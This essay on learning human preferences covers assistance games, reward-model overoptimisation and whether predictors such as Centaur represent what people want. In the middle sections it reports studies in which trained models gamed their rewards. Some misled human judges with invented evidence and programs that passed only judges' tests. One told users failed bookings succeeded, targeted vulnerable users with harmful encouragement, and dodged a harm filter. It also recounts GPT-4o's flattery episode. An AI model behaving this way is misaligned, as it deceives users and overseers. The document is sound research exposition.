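Limits on search leave the human model fixed while the agent acts. In an *assistance game*, the agent goes on learning what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot that receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

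In reward modelling, a person's approval determines the reward that the AI maximises, so the AI can gain by fooling her. In an assistance game, her approval is only evidence about θ. Fooling her doesn't change θ, so it brings the AI no reward by itself.

The game also gives people a reason to teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches teaches it less than someone who shows it where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot is left on the hot plate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as though the robot were not there is not always the human's best strategy, so a robot that assumes people act this way will misread some of what they do.

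A robot that is unsure of θ may have good reason to ask questions. Suppose a plan is worth 20 if the human wants it and −30 if she doesn't, and asking her lowers the total by 1. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants it, going ahead is worth 0 on average. Asking first is worth 11, because the robot can drop the plan if she says no. At 99%, going ahead is worth 19.5 and asking is worth 18.8, so the robot doesn't ask.

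### When the uncertainty runs out

Critics object that the robot is willing to defer only while it is uncertain. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current situation and its probabilities for θ. Once it has learned everything it can learn through its human model, further instructions barely change those probabilities. If the human model is wrong, the robot may by then be confident in the wrong θ.

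This could happen with the ticket buyer if the robot uses the earlier model that can't represent her bias. After watching her buy in 70% of 1,000 weeks, the robot estimates that a ticket is worth 1.85 to her, give or take 0.07. It starts buying tickets for her, and she tells it to stop. Under its human model, someone who wants tickets this much would still say "stop" by mistake about 30% of the time, so one protest is weak evidence. Even if the robot asks her 100 times and she says "stop" 73 times, its estimate falls only to 1.67, and it keeps buying.

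A robot that has learned the right θ no longer needs to defer, but this doesn't help when its model of humans is wrong.

A stronger reply is that the robot should never have ruled out bias. Suppose it also considers a model in which she is biased towards tickets when she is in the shop but not when she answers questions. This model fits both her purchases and her answers, which together are about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as probable under it as under the first model. Even if the robot had first given this second model a one-in-a-million chance, it would now be almost certain of it and would stop buying tickets.

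That works because her answers don't share the bias in her purchases. If she makes the same mistake in both, as people do with a convincing plastic strawberry, the robot can't use one to correct the other. It may stay uncertain forever, but it has no reason to ask her if it knows that no answer could resolve the uncertainty. It then acts on the probabilities its designers gave it at the start, unless they also told it to avoid plans that score very badly under one of the models.

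### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house out of blocks but can't see the person's plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to the blocks earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

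The program, AssistanceZero, has a neural network that predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to search ahead for good actions, as chess programs do. Training it takes far more practice than real people could provide, so it practises with a human model.

The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight human models with the recordings. The table shows the log loss of four of these models on people who were building alone.

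| Human model | Log loss per action | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans for reward, roughly following the Boltzmann rule | 12.23 | 99% |
| Plans for reward by searching ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and also plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model that only imitated people was the best at predicting their next action, but its small errors added up, and it built much more slowly than they did. The models that also planned how to finish the house were slightly worse at predicting single actions, but they matched people's progress better and seemed to produce the best assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore chose one of these over the model with the lowest log loss. The result suggests that including a representation of a person's goal can be useful even when it makes predictions of single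 actions slightly less accurate. It doesn't show that including one would also make predictions of whole sessions less accurate, since the imitator's errors add up over a session.

With the chosen human model, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

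The experiment shows that an assistance game can work with a huge number of goals. It doesn't test the objection about wrong human models, because each player copied a fixed plan and the assistant could represent every possible plan exactly, whereas nobody can list everything people might want from an AI.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the method for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They argue that an assistant would gain less by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would still give it a low reward. But if the simulated user and the judge learned from similar data, they might make the same mistakes. The judge is also a learned model of what people want, so an assistant trained to maximise its reward could learn to exploit the judge's errors.

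### What caution costs

All these limits also exclude some good plans. Suppose five reward models score a new medical treatment at 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 in their errors, and all score the existing treatment at 10. The lowest of the five scores for the new treatment will be about 6 on average, so an agent that uses the lowest score will usually choose the existing treatment, even if the new one is worth 12. A quantiliser that samples from plans people might come up with is unlikely to propose a treatment that nobody would have thought of.

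How much the penalty limits improvement varies a lot between tasks. In the diabetes simulation, the agent with the chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only 11%, presumably because the best policies were very different from the reference policy.

A commenter on Steiner's last essay points out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technology. Steiner had conceded that avoiding large effects could mean giving up a lot if people wanted to make big changes to the world. Steiner adds that these limits do little to prevent harm in familiar situations, so designers would also need other methods. He also thinks the limits let people express only a narrow range of wishes about how an AI should treat them. People could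 easily ask for a smaller λ or a larger q, but changing either number wouldn't correct an AI that misunderstood them.

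## Does strong optimisation find the errors in practice?

Designers should accept the drawbacks of limiting an agent's search only if agents actually find the errors in their models of humans. We can't settle whether they do by mathematics alone, because the results Kwa and colleagues proved depend partly on how common extreme errors are.

Nobody can observe true value directly, so experimenters have used a measurable substitute, such as a large reward model, a video game score or an answer key.

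### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as the true reward.

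They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve to the true reward for each:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

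reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

R(d) is the gain in true reward over the original model. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon further optimisation cancels the gain. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

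If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its largest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers to each prompt. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started, but Gao and colleagues found that it also has to move further than best-of-n to gain or lose the same amount.

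They worked out the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4 as the judge, found that a curve with the same shape as the earlier reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

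If well-behaved random noise were the only error in the reward model, true reward would have kept rising instead of falling. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the training data. The effect was weaker with larger reward models. It was also weaker with more training data, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because reward models trained on fewer learned almost nothing.

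"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both. This is somewhat reassuring, because a more capable model might have found the errors sooner, but it rests on only two sizes. The paper also suggests that none of its models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warns that its curves might not hold for models that were.

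In this experiment, the true reward fell even though the labels were correct by definition. Real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues say their design leaves this out.

### Cooking with a learned partner

An earlier experiment tested a human model against real people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players make onion soup in a cramped kitchen and earn 20 points for each bowl they serve. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, divided the recordings in two, and trained a program to imitate the players in each half. The first program was the human model, and the second stood in for people the agent had never met.

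The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning to score as many points as possible alongside the human model. For comparison, they trained other agents by having them play with copies of themselves or with a small group of agents. These agents did very well with the partners they had trained with and much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself.

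Sixty people then played with one agent each. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both rivals in three of the kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner also did better than two people playing together. Its advantage over the rivals was smaller than when it played with the stand-in, possibly because people learned to work around a stubborn partner and the stand-in couldn't. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the players mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the agent trained with copies of itself fell just short of statistical significance.

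So an agent can optimise hard against a crude human model and still be more useful to people than one with no human model. In a second test, Carroll and colleagues gave the human model to a planner, which searched for a nearly perfect sequence of moves. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner. But when it planned with the human model and played with the stand-in, it often got stuck in loops and scored far less, even though the human model and the stand-in had both learned from people playing the same game. The planner failed partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make the search manageable.

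The agent in these tests was given its partner's goal, which was to score points. A wrong prediction could therefore make it deliver less soup, but couldn't lead it to pursue the wrong goal.

### Approval without improvement

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the people who judge an AI can be wrong. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

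For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. For programs, they used an automatic scorer that ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who checked programs tended to write a few simple tests. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers compared these verdicts with an answer key.

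| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

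The share of correct outputs hardly rose in any of the three cases, but the models became better at getting people to accept wrong outputs. They invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test a judge wrote. The trained model's program passed 27% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote.

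Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for outputs that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than before, which suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem. The judges spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models', so they hadn't become lazier.

True performance stayed nearly flat here while approval rose, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiment it fell. In one way the flat result is more worrying, because a developer who relied on approval would have seen steady progress and kept going. Judges with more time might have caught more mistakes, and nobody knows how the result would change with much larger models. But these judges had no part in the training. The models learned to exploit the reward, and what they learned also worked on people, presumably because the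 reward shared people's weaknesses.

### Blocking a lie

An AI that learns directly from its users' ratings has a more obvious way to cheat. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained language model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, so an automatic scorer stood in for live feedback.

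In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist, about topics such as drug use or violence, and some of them gave better ratings when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to encourage those users.

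Most real people might not reward a therapist for bad advice, so Williams and colleagues cut the share of users who did so to 2%. The assistant learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show the harm, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

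They then tried to fix the training. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. They also used another language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the assistant could learn from them. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

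This is a nearest unblocked strategy in a real training run. The filter removed the lie but left the reason for it, which was that users gave bad ratings when they heard about an error. The filter often reduced harm in these experiments, though, and the researchers had chosen settings where they expected trouble. In one setting, users who took up a harmful habit enjoyed it and rated the assistant more highly, and the researchers call this feedback unrealistic.

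Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The model had done well in the usual evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. This evidence comes from human feedback on a very large scale, but the explanation is the company's own, given after the event, and no controlled experiment separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

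### Would a better reward model help?

Two results suggest that designers will find it harder than it sounds to keep ahead of these errors by making reward models more accurate, which weakens the case that accuracy is enough.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy can mislead even when a reward model makes no mistakes. Developers usually measure accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that a reward model puts in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the answers a language model is likely to write all get nearly the same score, training has almost nothing to push it towards the better ones. Razin and colleagues prove that the time training takes to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

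(variance of the learned reward)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the answers that the language model gives at the start. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the time is ten times as long.

Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often, and their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and uses the rest of its range to mark down gibberish that the language model never writes. Reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. A orders all three pairs correctly, while B wrongly puts the second answer above the third. But at the start of training, B raises the true average about 450 times as fast as A, because it pushes the language model strongly away from the worst answer. If training with B goes on long enough, the language model settles on the second answer, which B overrates, and the true average falls back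 to its starting value of 0.5. With A, the true average would eventually reach 1, but developers might stop training long before then.

So which reward model is better depends on when training stops. It also depends on the language model, because a different one might write answers that A separates well. Razin and colleagues confirmed the main pattern in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and found that training on a learned reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. Their result is about slow learning, not harmful plans, but it counts against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone. It also means that a quick early improvement is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise further.

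The second result concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. They assume that the true values of answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer suits the prompt. The part with M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The agent has no data on any others, so on average it can't do better than to pick the best suitable answer among those compared. As in the optimiser's curse, the best of many draws rises only slowly with the number of draws.

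If p is 10%, for instance, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit only from 3.3 to 4.9 standard deviations. As a rule of thumb based on the formula, designers can let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If they allow less, they miss out on improvement, and if they allow more, they risk overoptimisation.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward they could reach closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line, so the experiment barely distinguishes between the first two.

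Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and didn't train a language model on the rewards. Their result is also the optimistic case, because the labels came from the true reward and had none of the consistent mistakes that people make. The only mistakes were random ones, in some of the runs.

### Stopping in time

Optimists can accept nearly all of this, because a curve that rises and then falls does no harm if developers stop near the top. They don't have to stop at exactly the right point. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, going 40% past the best distance loses only 16% of the gain. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, so developers who use one may stop before the fall without knowing where it begins.

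Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply if each round behaved like the first and the distances simply added up. The gain after k rounds would be

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

With four rounds instead of one, the model could go four times as far before true reward began to fall, and would gain four times as much. The researchers expect this to stop working after some number of rounds. Carroll and colleagues suggest repairing human models in a similar way, by recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the human model on those games. The GPT-4o episode also fits this reading, since people noticed the bad update after its public release and the company withdrew it within days.

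The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the true reward, and Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best stopping point for each reward model. Outside an experiment, developers would have to rely on something like people's approval, which rose in Wen and colleagues' study while correctness did not. Suppose true reward follows the earlier best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, while approval follows one with β = 0.1 because people overlook half of the damage. A developer who can see only approval would stop at its peak, d = 5, where the whole gain in true reward has been lost.

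New comparisons have the same limit. They correct errors that come from too little data, because people can label the strange answers the agent has started to give, but they don't correct errors that people repeat in every round. For the same reason, the quick withdrawal of GPT-4o is only partly reassuring. Flattery on that scale was easy to see, whereas the judges in Wen and colleagues' study didn't notice that they were accepting more wrong answers.

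On present evidence, optimisation does find errors in learned rewards, and it can do so with small models and ordinary training methods. The resulting harm varies a great deal between experiments.

None of these experiments blocked a bad human model and then checked whether the next one had the same fault. An experiment that did could do much to settle the disagreement. Researchers could take a task with an answer key, like Wen and colleagues' questions, and hide the key from the developers. The developers would train a human model on the judgements of hurried people, optimise an agent against it, and use their own measurements to decide when to stop. An outsider would then use the key to measure how much harm the agent had done and tell the developers about one kind of error. The developers would change the selection criterion to rule out models with that error, and start again with a stronger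 agent.

The optimists would be right if the developers usually stopped optimising near the point where true value peaks, and if each correction removed a good part of the remaining harm. If the harm halved each round, for example, the total would always be less than twice the harm of the first round. The critics would be right if true value kept falling while the developers' measurements improved, and if each new human model did about as much harm as the last. Ten rounds would then do about ten times the harm of one, and the developers would have no sign that the next round would do less.

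## Do systems trained to predict people represent their wants?

Optimising a human model would do less damage if the model already represented what people want. Wentworth's natural-abstraction argument gives a reason to expect that good predictors do represent this, and Steiner's argument gives a reason to doubt it. Researchers can now compare both arguments with real systems that predict people well.

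### Centaur

The main case is Centaur, a program that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and rewrote every session as text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They call the collection Psych-101. A typical session explains that there are two slot machines and the aim is to win points, then lists which machine the participant chose each time and how many points they won.

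Centaur consists of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, and a small set of added parameters (0.15% as many). Training left the original parameters unchanged. It adjusted only the new ones to lower the log loss on participants' choices, and nothing in it rewarded Centaur for representing wants.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments not in Psych-101. One was a familiar game with a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, whereas the games in Psych-101 had either two or more than three. A third used logic questions based on a law school admission test. The table compares Centaur's log loss with that of Llama before the extra training and of models that psychologists had designed for each kind of experiment.

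| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

On the familiar experiments, Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models, and it beat them in all but one experiment. But the psychologists' models were not always strong. With three slot machines, their model was barely better than guessing evenly, which gives a log loss of 1.10. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) adds that the procedure puts such models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately and then predict that person's other choices.

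Centaur's accuracy is also only limited evidence that it represents what people want. In many of these experiments, the researchers tell participants what to aim for, so Centaur mostly has to predict how people explore, learn and forget. Some experiments do depend on preferences, such as a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4. But a program could learn how often people take the certain option without representing safety as something they want.

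One of the paper's side studies is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that good predictors are intelligible. Participants chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model proposed a simple rule for how people chose, but it fitted the choices much less well than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues then revised the rule by looking at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. The revised rule fitted about as well as Centaur, and a person can read it. However, it describes how people combine ratings, on the assumption that they want the better product.

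### Similarity to brain activity

Binz and colleagues also claim that training on choices made Centaur's internal states more like human brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a game. For each person and brain region, they fitted a weighted sum of Centaur's internal numbers to predict the activity. Centaur's numbers predicted it better than Llama's did, and much better than those of a psychologists' model.

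In a second test, five people read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. Here Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny, a difference of 0.007 in correlation. It was barely statistically significant when the researchers pooled all the network's layers, and not significant in any single layer.

This method detects any information that Centaur and the brain share. Both have to keep track of recent events in the game, such as whether the last choice was rewarded, and this alone could produce a correlation. The result therefore doesn't establish whether Centaur represents wants.

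### Taking away the instructions

Several critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without making much use of the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that it beat the psychologists' models even when they gave it no task, and that on other tasks it did worse than those models once they removed the participant's earlier choices. A program can exploit patterns in people's choices. For example, if someone presses the same key as last time in 80% of trials, a rule based only on this has a log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

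Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the list of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. But it did best with the original text on every task, so it was using some of the information they removed.

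The order to press J is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur learned to predict what a participant did next, and after a few trials the record shows the participant pressing other keys too. A predictor that understood the order perfectly, and reasoned about what the participant was trying to do, would conclude that they were ignoring it. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) makes the related point that Centaur has the same task in every experiment, which is to finish a story about somebody else taking part in one.

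Binz and colleagues don't seem to have answered these criticisms directly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not replied to questions about Liu and Ding's findings by the time it was published. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study and thinks that four tasks don't refute the research programme but do shift the burden of proof. In the original paper, Binz and colleagues described Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind and left the theory itself for later.

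The most thorough test so far used other models trained on the same data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained models with up to 14 billion internal numbers on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much predictive information survived:

R = (chance loss − loss with altered text) / (chance loss − loss with full text)

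R is 1 if the model's loss doesn't rise and 0 if the model does no better than chance. For example, in a task with two options, where guessing at chance gives a loss of 0.69, a model whose loss rises from 0.49 to 0.52 has an R of 0.85.

Without the instructions, R averaged 0.84 across eight models. Oh and Gobet then cut the instructions to a bare list of the possible responses and replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points". R fell to −0.12, and to −0.26 when only the earlier choices were left. So these models depended heavily on the content of the experiment, and patterns in the choices could not explain their success. But the negative values suggest that the altered text confused the models as well as depriving them of information, because a model that knew nothing could have scored 0 by guessing evenly.

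This shows that at least the models Oh and Gobet trained do more than continue a pattern of key presses, but it doesn't show that they represent wants. The instructions usually state a participant's goal, yet removing them caused only about an eighth of the total loss. Perhaps the models could infer the goal from the points that people won, or perhaps they never needed it.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model's accuracy on familiar experiments is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. The eight models' log losses ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 on Psych-101, and from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. All 14 models that they trained beat the best untrained model on Psych-101, but only three did so on the new experiments.

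### Predicting a choice and making one

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur would behave like a person when it made all the choices itself. In one game, the first of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%. After 50 trials, the payout rates swap. Suppose someone plays the first machine for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts each choice will repeat the last one is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a player who followed this rule would never change machine.

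Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, though the choices came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama adapted more appropriately. The human models in the Minecraft study showed a similar gap between how well they predicted and how well they played.

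Someone who wants points will try the other machine when the first stops giving any. In some runs Centaur never did, which is evidence that nothing like a want for points was controlling its choices there. This happened only in some runs of one game, but it is the kind of failure one would expect from a predictor that matches behaviour.

A second game gave more mixed results. People explore more when they have many choices left, which makes sense if they want points over the whole game. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in the same type of game, Centaur won about as many points as people (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's average score without matching their pattern of choices.

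Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory differed considerably from a person's. If an AI's model of humans never forgets, the AI may mistake people's forgetfulness for something they want.

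### Looking for beliefs inside language models

Behavioural tests can't settle what a model represents, so some researchers examine its internal states. They usually do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on those states.

Suppose a language model reads a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a green one. Maxi now has a false belief about where it is. While the model reads, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The probe estimates

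P(Maxi believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit many stories in which they know what the character believes, then try the probe on new stories. If it does well, the internal state contains information about the belief in an easily readable form. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might work out the belief for itself from other information in h.

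Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed two language models of about 7 billion parameters. The probes could read off both what a character in a story believed and what was really the case, though accuracy varied between tasks and was generally better for the real situation. They also report that altering these internal states changed how well the models answered questions about such stories. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many parts of a model that handles video also carry information about a character's belief. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that these representations become more reliable in larger models.

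These findings are some evidence that a good predictor would have a use for something like a belief. Nobody trained these models specifically to keep a character's view of the world separate from the facts. But the intentional stance also involves wants, which are harder to probe for. Researchers can correctly label what Maxi believes because the text of the story settles it, but there is no agreed label for what the long-term smoker wants. A probe trained on easy cases might learn to detect what people would *say* someone wants, as the human simulator does in the diamond example.

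A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a network is trained on stories and then trained to predict lottery sales. It might still contain a number for how much a buyer wants money, even if its predictions depend only on another number, for how often she buys on paydays. A probe could still read the number for wanting money, and designers might then build an AI that acts on it. But errors in that number would not have raised the log loss on her purchases, so training on them would not have corrected it.

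### Small changes to the story

Even a representation that a model uses may work only in familiar stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the leading language models now match people on many tests of reasoning about other minds, but that simple changes to a test's format can still disrupt their performance. Tomer Ullman's *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023, cited in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025) reported the same problem in earlier models.

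For example, a tester could give the cupboards glass doors, so that Maxi sees where the chocolate is as soon as he comes back. A model that inferred his belief from what he could see would change its answer, but one that had learned how such stories usually go might still predict that he will look in the blue cupboard.

The second weakness the review describes is that models don't always act on their own predictions. A model may give a correct answer about what another player believes and then make a move that doesn't take that belief into account. Similarly, an AI that is supposed to serve people might answer questions about what they want well and still not act on those answers.

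### Wants that researchers can assign

A better experiment would assign each participant a want, so that the researchers know what it is. Suppose participants move through rooms that each have two doors, with red tokens always behind the left door and blue tokens always behind the right. The researchers privately tell each participant which colour they can exchange for money. They then train a predictor on descriptions of the rooms and the participants' choices, leaving out of the data which colour each participant wants.

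In these rooms, the predictor can do equally well by learning that a participant wants red tokens or that she goes left. If she goes left 90% of the time and the predictor expects this, its log loss is 0.33 either way. The researchers would then test it in situations that were absent from its training data:

| Change | Prediction from wants | Prediction from past behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tokens visibly swap sides | She goes right | She goes left |
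| A hatch in the floor offers red tokens with less effort | She uses the hatch | She goes left |
| Someone falsely tells her that the tokens have swapped | She goes right, but still wants red | She goes left |
| Researchers alter the predictor's internal state from "wants red" to "wants blue" | She does whatever gets blue tokens | No consistent change |

Real participants would also face the first three changes, to show what people do. If 90% of them chose the right-hand door after the tokens were swapped, a predictor that based its predictions on what people want could keep its log loss at 0.33, while one that still assigned 90% probability to the left-hand door would have a log loss of 2.08.

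The false information matters because it leads the participant to make a mistake without changing what she wants. A predictor might correctly expect her to go right and yet represent her as now wanting blue tokens. An AI that relied on this representation would bring her the wrong tokens.

The last test checks whether the representation drives the predictions. Researchers would use a probe to find where the predictor represents the wanted colour, change that representation, and see whether the predictions change sensibly in every kind of room. They would also make random changes of the same size for comparison. Steiner's imagined model, which has no single part for wanting, might pass the first two tests and fail this one.

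A predictor that passed all four tests would provide real support for the view that accuracy can produce the intended model. But the tests cover an easy case, in which each person has one want and nobody disagrees about what it is. The ticket buyer wants several things at once, and researchers can't look up which of them she would stand by.
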